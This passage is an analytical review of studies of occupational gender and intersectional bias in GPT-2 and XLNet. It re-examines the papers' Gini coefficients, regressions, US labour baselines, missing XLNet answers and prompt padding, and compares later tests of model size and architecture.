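|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.018 |
| Ethnicity | 0.939 | 0.956 | 0.017 |
| Religion | 0.929 | 0.956 | 0.027 |
| Sexuality | 0.935 | 0.958 | 0.023 |
| Politics | 0.942 | 0.951 | 0.009 |

Women have the higher figure in every row. According to the paper's abstract, the jobs GPT-2 gives women are less diverse, "especially for intersections". This is true of religion and sexuality, where the gap between women and men is larger than in the base prompts, but the gap is about the same for ethnicity and half as large for politics.

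Rare jobs push up the Gini coefficient. Suppose a model gives ten jobs 100 mentions each, for a coefficient of 0. If it also names ten other jobs once each, the coefficient rises to 0.49, even though the model's output is slightly more varied. A higher Gini coefficient for women could therefore mean that a few jobs dominate, that GPT-2 names more rare jobs for women, or both.

An appendix to the paper suggests that the jobs GPT-2 gives to women may be both more concentrated and more varied than those it gives to men. As part of their test of temperature and top-k, Kirk and colleagues generated 1,000 new sentences for each gender at the default settings. The five most common jobs made up a larger share of the answers for women (0.205) than for men (0.173), in line with the main result. But GPT-2 named 250 different jobs for women and 228 for men, and it took 97 jobs to cover 95 percent of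 the answers for women, compared with 82 for men.

This small test is unreliable, though. The accompanying chart reverses the table's order, with 102 jobs for men and 95 for women at the same default settings. The table's difference of 22 titles between two batches of 1,000 sentences could also be chance. Some of the top-five shares elsewhere in the table are impossible. With top-k at 10, the table gives men 51 different jobs and a top-five share of 0.056, but the five most common of 51 jobs must account for at least 5/51, or 0.098. The main experiment, also at the default settings, had top-five shares of 0.41 and 0.24, which are much too far from this test's 0.205 and 0.173 for sampling error to explain.

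The main experiment has seven times as many sentences per prompt, so it deserves more weight. It supports the claim that GPT-2 concentrates women in a few common jobs. The paper doesn't give the total number of different job titles in this experiment, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 also produces fewer different jobs for women.

### Measuring what an intersection adds

Long lists of jobs don't show whether "Hindu woman" has an effect beyond those of "Hindu" and "woman". To find out, Kirk and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each job. This is a statistical model of the probability p that a completion contains the job:

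$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Woman}+\sum_c\gamma_c\,\text{Identity}_c+\sum_c\delta_c\,(\text{Identity}_c\times\text{Woman})$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. "Woman" is 1 for prompts about a woman and 0 for prompts about a man, and each identity variable is 1 if the prompt includes that identity and 0 if it doesn't. β₀ is the log-odds for the base man, β₁ is the effect of changing "man" to "woman", γ is the effect of an identity on men, and δ is the interaction effect.

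GPT-2 gave the job of maid to 6 percent of women and 18 percent of Hindu women. The paper's lists stop at five jobs, so this example uses invented figures of 1 percent for men and 2 percent for Hindu men. Being a woman then multiplies the odds by 6.3, and being Hindu multiplies them by 2.0. Without an interaction, the odds for Hindu women would be 0.0101 × 6.3 × 2.0, or about 0.13, a probability of 11 percent. The actual 18 percent corresponds to odds of 0.22, which is 1.7 times as high, so δ is log 1.7, about 0.53.

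If GPT-2 had instead given the job of maid to 4 percent of Hindu men, the separate effects would predict 21 percent for Hindu women, and the interaction would be slightly negative. A striking figure for one group of women is therefore not evidence of an interaction without the figure for men of the same group.

The researchers fitted 262 such models and counted how often each effect was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5 percent of the time. They also measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², 1 − ln(L_M)/ln(L_0), where L_M is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and L_0 is the likelihood under a model with no predictors.

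| Identity | Jobs (one model each) | Gender significant | Interactions significant, average | Gain in fit from gender (points) | Gain in fit from interactions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 55 | 71% | 30% | 3.22 | 0.40 |
| Religion | 64 | 61% | 26% | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| Sexuality | 72 | 61% | 31% | 3.36 | 0.45 |
| Politics | 71 | 59% | 27% | 3.47 | 0.46 |

About 230 of the models' 826 interaction terms were significant, far more than the 40 or so expected by chance. But with 7,000 completions per prompt, even a small effect can reach significance, so these counts reveal little about the size of the effects. The gains in fit are more informative, and interactions improved fit only about an eighth as much as gender did. The abstract's description of interactions as "highly relevant" for job associations therefore seems too strong for the average job.

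However, averages can hide large effects in particular jobs. Some regressions failed to converge because the job varied too little across groups, so they could not measure some of the most lopsided combinations.

Interactions were significant most often for Hispanic women (38 percent of jobs) and Black women (36 percent), and least often for White women (16 percent). They were significant in 35 percent of jobs for lesbian women and 26 percent for straight women. The identity words also had strong effects on men. On average, a religion significantly changed men's odds in 66 percent of jobs, slightly more often than gender did in the same models.

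Kirk and colleagues seem to misread one of these results when they conclude that being Buddhist affects women's jobs less than men's. "Buddhist" changed men's odds in 78 percent of jobs, in more jobs than any other religion did, while the interaction between "Buddhist" and "woman" was significant in only 19 percent. An interaction near zero means that "Buddhist" multiplies the odds by about the same factor for both sexes. If it had affected only men, the interaction would have been large.

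The combinations that stand out in GPT-2's output are mostly predictable. Its rabbis are mainly Jewish men, its monks are largely Buddhist men, and its nuns are mainly Buddhist women. GPT-2 makes 4 percent of Buddhist men monks, and the researchers estimate that each of the roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres in the United States would need more than 70 monks for that to be accurate. Its massage therapists and graphic designers are mostly lesbian women, and its detectives and plumbers are mostly straight men. GPT-2 associates prostitution with women of all four ethnicities, but among men only with Black men.

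### Identity words and first names

When the prompt contains only a first name, GPT-2's most common jobs are writer and consultant for both sexes, usually followed by journalist. Women are also no longer concentrated in fewer jobs than men. In all five regions, the top five jobs account for a slightly larger share of men (32 to 35 percent) than of women (29 to 31 percent). GPT-2 still produces mechanic and salesman more often for men's names, and nurse and receptionist more often for women's, but the split is weaker than with "man" and "woman". The region a name comes from has less effect than its gender, and no job appears mainly with names from one region.

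Kirk and colleagues suggest that the association is weaker with names because GPT-2 has to infer a person's background from them. They also point out that writers tend to mention a person's religion when it matters to the story, so text about "a Buddhist man" differs from text about a man who happens to be Buddhist.

The template may matter just as much, because the name prompts leave out "the man" and "the woman" and so change the kind of sentence as well as the identity. Web pages often introduce people by name in short biographies, where "works as a writer" or "works as a consultant" would be natural. "The woman works as a" sounds more like a language exercise or a caption. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of a weaker identity signal. The regions are also too broad to compare with the ethnic labels, since a popular name from the Americas might be English, Spanish or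 Portuguese.

The researchers find it reassuring for automated CV screening that names trigger fewer stereotypes, but this conclusion is optimistic because the test involved no job applications.

### The comparison with American workers

For their labour-market baseline, the researchers used the 2019 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. They found counterparts in it for 44 of GPT-2's 50 most frequent jobs, all except clerk, technician, consultant, contractor, translator and prostitute. They added up the Bureau's categories where these were narrower than GPT-2's, such as the several kinds of teacher, and averaged GPT-2's figures where its titles were narrower, such as maid, housekeeper and cleaner.

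The order of jobs by share of women is largely the same in GPT-2's output as in US data. Kendall's tau between the two sets of shares is 0.628, which means that about 81 percent of job pairs are in the same order in both. The shares themselves match less closely, with Kirk and colleagues reporting a mean squared error of 0.0238, or a typical error of about 15 percentage points. In the base prompts, over 90 percent of the software engineers GPT-2 generates are men and over 90 percent of the prostitutes are women. Only writer, reporter and sales representative are close to an even split.

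GPT-2 does much worse at distributing people over jobs. The five most common jobs employ 17 percent of American women and 14 percent of American men, while GPT-2's top five make up 41 percent of the jobs it gives women and 24 percent of those it gives men. (The paper's text gives 10 percent for American men, but its table adds up to 14.) Some of the excess could come from wording, because people write "waitress" or "nurse" more readily than most of the 567 official occupations. But the researchers report that GPT-2 still clusters women in too few jobs when they compare identical categories. They find this clustering more worrying than GPT-2's choice of jobs for women, which are mostly jobs that women do hold.

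Kirk and colleagues chose a US baseline partly because half of Reddit's traffic came from the United States. They list the baseline's US focus and lack of informal work among the study's limits. They also note that people use "prostitute" as an insult, which may inflate the word's frequency in GPT-2's answers.

### Where the ethnic accuracy comes from

The paper also reports low errors for ethnicity, "especially for Asian and Black workers". These come from a comparison that needed an adjustment. GPT-2 received equal numbers of prompts for all eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, while the real workforce is mostly White. The researchers therefore multiplied each group's share of a job by

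$$\gamma(c)=\frac{G(c)\,E(c)}{0.125}$$

where G is the gender's share of US workers, E is the ethnicity's share, and 0.125 is each group's one-eighth share of the prompts. The factor ranges from 0.244 for Asian women to 3.294 for White men.

Now imagine a model that ignores ethnicity completely. If women get a share w of a job's mentions, each of the four groups of women gets w/4. With G = 0.47, the adjusted share is

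$$\frac{0.47\,E}{0.125}\times\frac{w}{4}=0.94\,E\,w$$

Asian women belong to a group that makes up 6.5 percent of workers, and their predicted share of any job cannot exceed 6.1 percent. Their real share is also small in nearly every job, so the error has to be small regardless of what the model has learned about them.

The estimate below of such a model's errors uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 29 of the matched categories (all except bus, taxi and truck drivers). It assumes that the model is exactly as wrong about gender as GPT-2, and that its gender errors are unrelated to its ethnicity errors.

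| Group | GPT-2's mean squared error | Estimated error of a model that ignores ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Black women | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| Hispanic women | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |
| White women | 0.0182 | 0.0154 |

GPT-2 is no more accurate than a model that ignores ethnicity. The errors are smallest for Asian and Black women because those groups are the smallest. In the regressions, ethnic words change the jobs GPT-2 assigns, but the changes don't bring its job distribution visibly closer to that of the American workforce.

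Among maids and cleaners, 49.2 percent are Hispanic and 89.0 percent are women. The researchers estimate that Hispanic women hold 43.8 percent of these jobs. A prediction based on the share of women but not on ethnicity would be 15.7 percent, 28 points too low. GPT-2's prediction was 34 points too low.

The rank correlations for the four ethnic groups, which range from 0.428 to 0.664, are not independent evidence either. Women's share of these jobs varies so widely, from 2 to 93 percent, that it is enough to put the jobs in roughly the right order for women of any ethnicity.

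Kirk and colleagues found no US figures that combined gender and ethnicity, so for their baseline they assumed that women's share of a job is the same in every ethnic group. This assumption rules out any interaction between gender and ethnicity, so the baseline can't show whether GPT-2's interactions resemble real ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does publish combined figures for broad groups of occupations, in *Employed persons by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex*. In 2019, women were about 53 percent of Black workers but only 43 percent of Hispanic workers, and 27.6 percent of employed Black women worked in service occupations, compared with 19.5 percent of employed White women.

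The ethnic categories also overlap. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020), 89 percent of Hispanic people in the labour force were White. The four population shares in the adjustment add up to 114 percent. In the prompts given to GPT-2, "White" and "Hispanic" are separate groups.

### Shares closer to parity

In jobs where women make up less than 25 percent of American workers, the share of women in GPT-2's output was on average 8.7 percentage points higher than the actual share. In jobs where they make up more than 75 percent, it was 6.5 points lower. Kirk and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 brings skewed distributions closer to parity, with exceptions such as social workers, where its share of women was too high. They suggest, but didn't test, that this happens because writers focus more on exceptional cases, such as men who work as nurses, which are then overrepresented in the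 training corpus.

The adjustment probably produces more than half of the 6.5-point shortfall in female-dominated jobs. For the base prompts, it multiplies women's shares by 0.94 and men's by 1.06, apparently without rescaling the two to total 100 percent, so a job that GPT-2 gave only to women would come out at 94 percent. If women have 86 percent of a job's mentions, the adjustment gives 80.8 percent for women and 14.8 percent for men, a total of 95.6. Rescaling these to total 100 would give women 84.5 percent. With this correction, the shortfall would be closer to 3 points, and the excess in male-dominated jobs would barely change.

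Noise is another possible explanation, but only if it shifts the averages. Random sampling of sentences wouldn't, because it raises a job's share of women as often as it lowers it. The averages would shift if GPT-2 sometimes chose jobs without regard to the word "man" or "woman". If it did so in a tenth of its sentences and otherwise matched the US figures, that tenth would split every job evenly between men and women. Women's share would then rise by about 4 points in the male-dominated jobs and fall by about 4 in the female-dominated ones. This is enough to explain the corrected shortfall, but only about half of the excess.

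The choice of jobs also makes GPT-2 more likely to appear closer to parity than the American workforce. The researchers picked the jobs with the most extreme US figures, and if GPT-2's shares match those figures imperfectly, they will usually look less extreme. Only 1.9 percent of American car mechanics are women, for example, so GPT-2's share could hardly be much lower. It would be useful to check the jobs where GPT-2's own shares are most extreme, because the same imperfect match could then make the American workforce look closer to parity.

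## 2021: the same test on XLNet

Kirk and colleagues repeated their job test on XLNet to check that their findings were not specific to GPT-2. XLNet's output also concentrated women in fewer jobs than men, mostly in domestic and caring work. However, the strength of the pattern and the effect of adding an identity differed between the two models, and many of XLNet's sentences did not name a job. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the direction of the bias carries over between models, but weak evidence that anything else does.

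Kirk and colleagues picked XLNet because it was the second most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face in May 2021. Six of the top ten were versions of GPT-2, and XLNet was the most popular alternative, though its popularity doesn't mean it generates good text. The February version covered only the two base prompts, with 7,000 XLNet sentences for each. By October the researchers had added the identity prompts and apparently the first names too, since their chart of missing job titles includes both. The final appendix gives clustering figures for the identities but doesn't list their jobs, and gives no job results for the names.

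### The jobs XLNet names

| Base prompt | Five most common jobs in XLNet (percent) | Top five together |
|---|---|---|
| Women | maid 27, waitress 14, prostitute 5, servant 4, nurse 4 | 54 |
| Men | carpenter 11, mechanic 7, maid 5, waiter 5, taxi driver 4 | 32 |

More than a quarter of the jobs XLNet generates for women are "maid", compared with 6 percent in GPT-2. "Waitress" makes up 14 percent in both models, while "nurse" falls from 11 percent in GPT-2 to 4 percent in XLNet. Maid, waitress and nurse are among the top five jobs for women in both models, while only mechanic and waiter are in the top five for men in both.

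XLNet also gives "maid" as the job for 5 percent of men, which the researchers did not see with GPT-2. "Maid" is a very common answer in XLNet overall, but it is still skewed toward women. If men and women had about the same number of usable answers, women would account for about 84 percent of XLNet's maids.

The study's *Supplementary Appendix* charts the 53 jobs that XLNet mentioned more than 35 times for the base prompts, ordered from most male to most female. Printer, construction worker, mechanical engineer and plumber are at the male end, and waitress, hostess, secretary, nurse and nanny are at the female end. Most of this is similar to GPT-2's answers.

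A few jobs don't fit the pattern. In XLNet, bartender and gardener are further towards the female end than maid, so women probably make up more than four fifths of its bartenders and gardeners. In GPT-2, bartender is among the five most common jobs for Black, Hispanic and White men, but not for women of any of those groups. The gender associated with bartenders therefore seems to differ between the two models, although this compares XLNet's base prompts with GPT-2 prompts that specify ethnicity. XLNet's teachers are also slightly more male than its labourers, whereas GPT-2 associates labourers with men and gives the job of teacher to 5 percent of women but no more than about 3 percent of men.

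XLNet's jobs also sound more old-fashioned. Its list includes tailor, weaver, hunter, shoemaker, dressmaker, merchant and servant. It doesn't include security guard, GPT-2's most common job for men, or receptionist, which GPT-2 gave to 5 percent of women. Neither title appeared more than 35 times in 14,000 sentences, so the published results can't show whether XLNet links each job to the same gender as GPT-2 does.

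Training text could explain some of this. XLNet's corpus includes all of BERT's books and Wikipedia articles, and its answers look more like BERT's than like GPT-2's. In Hugging Face's demonstration of BERT, four of the top five jobs for women and three of the top five for men were also in XLNet's top five. GPT-2 shared three jobs with XLNet for women and two for men. Each list has only five jobs, so a difference of one job is weak evidence at best.

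### Fewer jobs, but a lower Gini coefficient

The table shows how many jobs it takes to cover 50 percent and 90 percent of the answers in each version of the study.

| Model | Half, women | Half, men | 90 percent, women | 90 percent, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 16 | 43 | 66 |
| XLNet, February 2021 | 5 | 11 | 31 | 46 |
| XLNet, October 2021 | 6 | 9 | 23 | 30 |

Both models name fewer different jobs for women than for men in every comparison, and XLNet names fewer than GPT-2 for each sex. The gap between the sexes is not clearly larger in XLNet. In the October figures, it takes two thirds as many jobs to cover half of the answers for women as for men in XLNet, and half as many in GPT-2.

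The October count of six jobs to reach half of the answers for women doesn't agree with the list of top jobs, in which five make up 54 percent. The February count of five does fit, and the list is the same in both versions, so the researchers probably updated the counts but not the list. The chart labels its curves "average" while its caption describes the base case, so the new counts may instead be averages over several groups of prompts. Either way, a difference of one or two jobs between the models means little.

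The Gini coefficient, which is higher when mentions are more concentrated, gives a different impression.

| Prompts | XLNet, men | XLNet, women | Difference | Difference in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.825 | 0.899 | 0.074 | 0.018 |
| Religion | 0.912 | 0.922 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| Sexuality | 0.929 | 0.950 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| Ethnicity | 0.925 | 0.936 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Politics | 0.909 | 0.928 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

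In GPT-2, each of the five figures for women was higher than all five figures for men. This does not hold in XLNet, where the figure for women in the base prompts (0.899) is lower than the figures for men in all four identity categories. Women have the higher figure in 18 of the 25 possible pairings between a figure for women and a figure for men.

Most of those pairs, however, differ in more than gender. Comparing base women with gay and straight men, for example, also adds a sexuality. In the five pairs that change only the gender, women have the higher figure every time, as they do in GPT-2, which is the best evidence in the appendix that clustering carries over to XLNet. The researchers give no margins of error, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the smaller differences, such as the 0.010 for religion.

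The XLNet results don't support the abstract's claim that women's jobs are less diverse "especially for intersections". The gap between women and men is 0.074 in the base prompts and 0.021 or less in prompts that include an identity. Adding an identity raises women's figures by 3 to 6 percent and men's by 10 to 13 percent, whereas in GPT-2 it changes men's figure by 1 percent or less. In both models, women's figure is highest in the sexuality prompts.

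The reason men's figure jumps so much in XLNet is unclear. Identity words may actually narrow the range of jobs that XLNet generates for men. Sample size could also contribute, because there were 7,000 base sentences for each gender and 35,000 religious ones. If the researchers pooled the religions, the larger sample would include more rare jobs, which raise the Gini coefficient. But GPT-2's samples differed in the same way and its figures barely moved, so sample size can't be the whole explanation. The base figures might also come from the separate February run.

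The other puzzle is that XLNet needs fewer jobs than GPT-2 to cover most of its answers, yet has a lower Gini coefficient in every row. The cause is probably rare jobs. Suppose a model names four jobs, with 70, 10, 10 and 10 mentions. The coefficient is

$$G=\frac{2\,(1\cdot 10+2\cdot 10+3\cdot 10+4\cdot 70)}{4\cdot 100}-\frac{5}{4}=0.45$$

Now suppose the model also names six other jobs once each. The total rises to 106 mentions over ten jobs, and the coefficient becomes

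$$G=\frac{2\,(21+70+80+90+700)}{10\cdot 106}-\frac{11}{10}=0.71$$

(The 21 is the sum of the first six ranks, each multiplied by one mention.) The most common job has fallen from 70 to 66 percent of the mentions, and covering 90 percent now takes four jobs instead of three. The model has become slightly less clustered by job counts, but appears much more clustered by the Gini coefficient.

GPT-2 resembles the second case, with answers spread over more jobs and a longer tail of rare ones. The published figures for men in the base prompts allow a rough check. Half of XLNet's answers fall in 9 jobs and 90 percent in 30, so its coefficient of 0.825 is possible only if it named at most about 310 different jobs. For GPT-2, the corresponding counts are 16 and 66 jobs, and its coefficient of 0.933 requires at least about 370 different jobs. This assumes that the figures for each model describe the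 same set of sentences, which is doubtful for XLNet. With the February job counts, XLNet's limit would be about 440, and the two ranges would overlap.

The job counts measure clustering more directly, and they indicate that XLNet clusters both sexes more than GPT-2 does. But they include only sentences in which the software found a job.

### The missing answers

In the February run, the job-finding program found no title in 4,442 of XLNet's 14,000 sentences, or 31.7 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for GPT-2's identity prompts. Kirk and colleagues first suggested that this was because XLNet tends to add extra inverted commas. In the final version, they attribute most of the missing titles to XLNet "generating empty tokens", which left no text where the job should have been. They give no percentage for the extended run, but they include a chart and say that XLNet's rate of missing titles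 was much higher than GPT-2's.

They also conclude that these empty answers make XLNet's clustering more extreme than GPT-2's. Random blanks wouldn't have this effect. If a third of the answers were blank regardless of the job, every job would lose about a third of its mentions, and the percentages would stay about the same. Some rare jobs would disappear, which would tend to lower the Gini coefficient. For the blanks to increase clustering, XLNet would have to leave the answer blank more often where it would otherwise have named a less common job.

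Counting the blanks as answers shows how much this could matter. The calculation below uses the February loss for XLNet and the overall identity-prompt loss for GPT-2, and assumes that men and women lost equal shares of their sentences.

| Top five jobs as a share of | GPT-2, women | XLNet, women | GPT-2, men | XLNet, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a job | 41 | 54 | 24 | 32 |
| All sentences | 37 | 37 | 21 | 22 |

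If every blank had hidden a less common job, XLNet would cluster people about as much as GPT-2 does. That assumption is extreme, but nothing in the appendix rules out a milder version of it. The difference between women and men within XLNet is more reliable, because only a strong imbalance in the missing answers would remove it.

XLNet's share for maids would also remain higher than GPT-2's, whatever the blanks would have been. The job would account for 18 percent of XLNet's sentences about women even if none of its blanks had been "maid", while GPT-2 would reach only about 16 percent if all of its blanks had been.

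The blanks also seem to have caused a labelling error. According to the caption of the 53-job chart, those jobs make up 65 percent of XLNet's valid responses. But if 23 jobs cover 90 percent of the valid responses for women and 30 cover 90 percent for men, 53 jobs are enough to cover 90 percent of all valid responses. The 65 percent makes more sense as a share of all sentences, including blanks. With 31.7 percent of sentences lost, that would be about 95 percent of the valid responses.

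### Why XLNet struggles with short prompts

XLNet learned to fill in parts of long passages, so continuing the job test's five-word opening, "The woman works as a", is an unusual task for it. The developer rusiaaman explains in *XLnet gen*, an unofficial program for writing text with the model, that XLNet was trained to predict 85 tokens in each 512-token passage. The other 427 tokens served as context, and each could draw on those before and after it.

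rusiaaman found that short openings led to "gibberish predictions" and got around this by putting a fixed passage of unrelated text before the user's prompt. The output also improved greatly when the program recalculated the whole context after each new token, instead of working strictly from left to right. Some faults remained, including empty quotation marks and strings of hyphens. rusiaaman blames the training data for these, suspecting a bug in the tool that extracts text from Wikipedia. This would fit the extra inverted commas that Kirk and colleagues noticed.

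Hugging Face adopted the fixed passage. In *Summary of the tasks*, a guide to its software, the company warns that XLNet and a similar model "often need to be padded to work well". Even with the padding, XLNet does poorly in the guide's own example, which has it continue a sentence about plans for a day of nice weather. The output repeats part of a word, mentions "a great time" and ends in a row of dots.

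The passage is about the Russian royal family and Grigori Rasputin. It starts with the discovery of Tsar Nicholas II's remains in 1991, then moves to western Siberia in 1883, where the young Rasputin's father and a group of men ask him to perform magic. Rasputin denounces a horse thief, and others chase and beat the man. Later, Rasputin sees the Virgin Mary and becomes a priest, and people beg for his blessing.

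Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.pipelines* shows what happens when someone uses the company's ready-made text generator with XLNet:

1. The software puts the Rasputin passage before the prompt, unless the user or the model's settings supply another one.
2. If the user has set a maximum length, it raises the limit by the length of the passage.
3. XLNet continues the combined text.
4. The software turns the tokens back into words and leaves out special markers, such as those for the end of a paragraph or document.
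5. It removes the passage, so the user sees only the prompt and its continuation.

Someone who typed "The woman works as a" would see no sign of the Rasputin passage in the result. GPT-2 receives no such passage by default. The fourth step may also explain the blanks. If XLNet predicted that the document ended after "works as a", the software would delete the end-of-document marker and return only the prompt.

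Kirk and colleagues don't say in the appendix whether they used this generator for XLNet, wrote their own code or changed the passage. The generator would have been the obvious choice, since they were studying models as a non-expert would find them. One sign that they may have kept the passage is that "magician" is among the 53 jobs that appeared more than 35 times in XLNet's output, near the male end. Such an odd job is more likely to come up often after a story in which a group of men ask a boy to perform magic. The hunters, weavers, merchants and servants on the list would also fit the story's setting, Siberia in 1883. But old books and encyclopedia articles contain plenty of these people too, so XLNet might have produced them without the passage.

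If the researchers did use the passage, it could have distorted the comparison. It would make old-fashioned jobs more likely and modern ones less likely, which could account for the missing receptionists and security guards. It might make "maid" in particular more likely, because household service was much more common in the 1880s. Nearly everyone in the story is a man, which could also affect how XLNet continues sentences about either sex. Because the same passage would precede the prompts for women and men, it could not by itself create a difference between them, but it could strengthen or weaken one that XLNet had already learned.

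Without the passage, XLNet would have had too little context, only five words. Neither set-up makes the test equivalent to the one on GPT-2. The default sampling settings may also differ, because Hugging Face stores them separately for each model, and the appendix lists none for XLNet.

XLNet is also easy to set up wrongly. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says that generating text in order with XLNet requires extra inputs to control which tokens it can use as context and which one it should predict. In the forum thread *Text generation with XLNet not working*, a user who had included the Rasputin passage asked XLNet to continue "How are you" and got ten commas. The user had put two parts of one of these inputs in the wrong order. In *Write With Transformers XLNet Broken*, another user, zanderbush, complained that Hugging Face's own demo had become much worse after a software update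 and now suggested "the" over and over. These are anecdotes, and there is no sign that Kirk and colleagues made such a mistake, but they show why a high rate of blank answers could reflect the software as much as the model.

The study's code is public on GitHub at oxai/intersectional_gpt2. A useful rerun would give both models the same neutral paragraph before each prompt, then repeat the test with a different paragraph. If the maids and magicians disappeared, the original passage would be the likely cause of their appearance.

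### Are the results "consistent across models"?

Kirk and colleagues state in the main text that the XLNet test verifies that their results are "consistent across models". This is largely fair for the direction of the bias, since both models link manual work to men and domestic and caring work to women, and both concentrate women in fewer jobs. Because the two models have such different designs, the shared direction makes it unlikely that left-to-right training alone produces the bias. It is weaker evidence of how widely the bias occurs in English writing, because XLNet's Common Crawl text may include some of the same web pages as GPT-2's corpus.

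The statement is too strong as a claim about the ranking of jobs. The researchers published no rank correlation between the two models' shares of women, though they calculated one between GPT-2 and the American workforce. The chart shows only some of the jobs GPT-2 names, and the positions of bartender, teacher and labourer suggest that the order differs in places.

The degree of bias clearly differs between the models for some jobs, especially "maid". Whether clustering differs depends on the measure and on what the blank sentences would have contained. XLNet had also scored lower than GPT-2 on StereoSet's one-sentence profession items, which suggested that its job stereotypes would be weaker. The writing test does not support this, although the two tests measure different things and XLNet did poorly at the basic task in both.

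The claim has the least support for intersections. The researchers ran the 262 regressions that measured interaction effects only on GPT-2's answers, so there is no test of whether, for example, Hispanic and Black women also have the most interactions in XLNet. The Gini table is a poor substitute because it measures how concentrated a list of jobs is, not which jobs are on it. Two groups could have the same coefficient without sharing a job. The table's limited evidence on intersections suggests a difference between the models, since identity words change men's clustering far more in XLNet than in GPT-2.

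The XLNet test also lacks a comparison with the American workforce. GPT-2's apparent shift towards parity, and its match with the real ranking of jobs by share of women, are therefore findings about GPT-2 only.

### Later tests of other models

No one seems to have repeated the full set of prompts on a third model and published the results in the same form. Two sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model that generates text from left to right like GPT-2, were good candidates even in 2021. Both were among the ten most downloaded text generators when Kirk and colleagues chose their models, and either would have avoided most of the trouble with short prompts.

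In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (July 2021), Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They combined up to three categories (gender, religion and disability) in each prompt, so they could examine intersections that a test of pairs can't. But they scored the sentiment of the sentences rather than counting jobs, so their results can't confirm or contradict the job patterns in GPT-2 and XLNet.

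In the February version of their study, Kirk and colleagues proposed running their method on GPT-3 to find out whether a larger model and corpus would increase or reduce the job bias. The later GPT-3 project that oxai hosts is instead about reducing bias in job advertisements that the model writes.

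## 2020 to 2023: why two models differ, from size and seed to wording

In Kirk and colleagues' test, XLNet gave 27 percent of women the job of maid, while GPT-2 gave it to only 6 percent. The two models differ in their training corpus, the order in which they predict tokens, how they split words into tokens, and perhaps whether the Rasputin passage came before the prompt. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the test can't separate their effects.

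Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups changed one factor at a time to try to find out why models differ in occupational bias. Their results make it hard to compare two models. Copies of one model that differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training text can differ widely in occupational bias, and whether GPT-2 or XLNet looks more biased depends on the test.

### GPT-2 and XLNet on the same sentences

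Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 that produce gender bias, and ran some of the same tests on XLNet and BERT. In one test, they gave a model an opening such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and measured how much the ratio rose:

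$$\text{total effect}=\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{man})/P(\text{she}\mid\text{man})}{P(\text{he}\mid\text{nurse})/P(\text{she}\mid\text{nurse})}-1$$

In their example, "he" has a probability of 3.1 percent after "nurse" and "she" has 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For stereotypically male jobs, they reversed the pronouns and substituted "woman". They used 17 sentence openings and 169 professions.

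Two other tests used WinoBias and Winogender, collections of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One WinoBias opening is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and measured how much the probability of "was screaming" rose relative to that of "was caring".

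| Model | WinoBias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.14 | 112 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.77 | 0.38 | 116 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.75 | 0.35 | 97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.05 | 0.36 | 225 |
| XLNet-base | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| XLNet-large | 1.14 | 0.41 | not given |
| BERT-base | 0.24 | 0.08 | 3.7 |
| BERT-large | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.8 |

XLNet scores slightly higher than the GPT-2 model of similar size on WinoBias and Winogender, but on professions, GPT-2 small scores about 150 times as high as XLNet-base.

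The professions result is probably not evidence that XLNet has weaker stereotypes. The total effect depends both on how strongly a model links "man" with "he" and on how it treats "nurse". When Vig and colleagues checked their openings, "he" was on average 22 times as likely as "she" after "man". A model with that ratio and no stereotype about nurses would give the two pronouns equal probability after "nurse" and have a total effect of about 21, so a score near zero doesn't mean a model is unbiased. If XLNet-base linked "man" with "he" that strongly, its score of 0.7 would require "he" to be about 13 times as likely as "she" after "nurse". More likely, XLNet hardly connects "man" with "he" after so short an opening, which would fit its trouble with Kirk and colleagues' prompts.

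For WinoBias and Winogender, Vig and colleagues dropped the sentences on which a model showed a negative effect, along with the lowest quarter of the positive ones, so every average had to be positive. Even an untrained GPT-2 small with random parameters scored 0.07 on WinoBias. The trained version scored 0.25 with the filter and 0.12 without it. XLNet-base's filtered score of 0.33 is far enough above 0.07 to suggest that it learned job stereotypes. But its lead over the trained GPT-2 small is hard to interpret, because the filter left a different set of sentences for each model.

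GPT-2 and XLNet are more clearly alike in where the bias arises. Vig and colleagues studied GPT-2 small's attention heads, which control how much each word draws on earlier ones. They set the heads to the values they would have had with the other pronoun. Changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. In XLNet-base, too, a few heads accounted for most of the effect. In BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under some scoring methods but not others.

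### Whether larger models are more biased

Size is easier to isolate than architecture because developers often release several sizes trained on the same text. GPT-2's WinoBias score rises from 0.25 in the small version to 1.05 in the largest, and its StereoSet scores also rise with size. Its professions scores show no steady trend.

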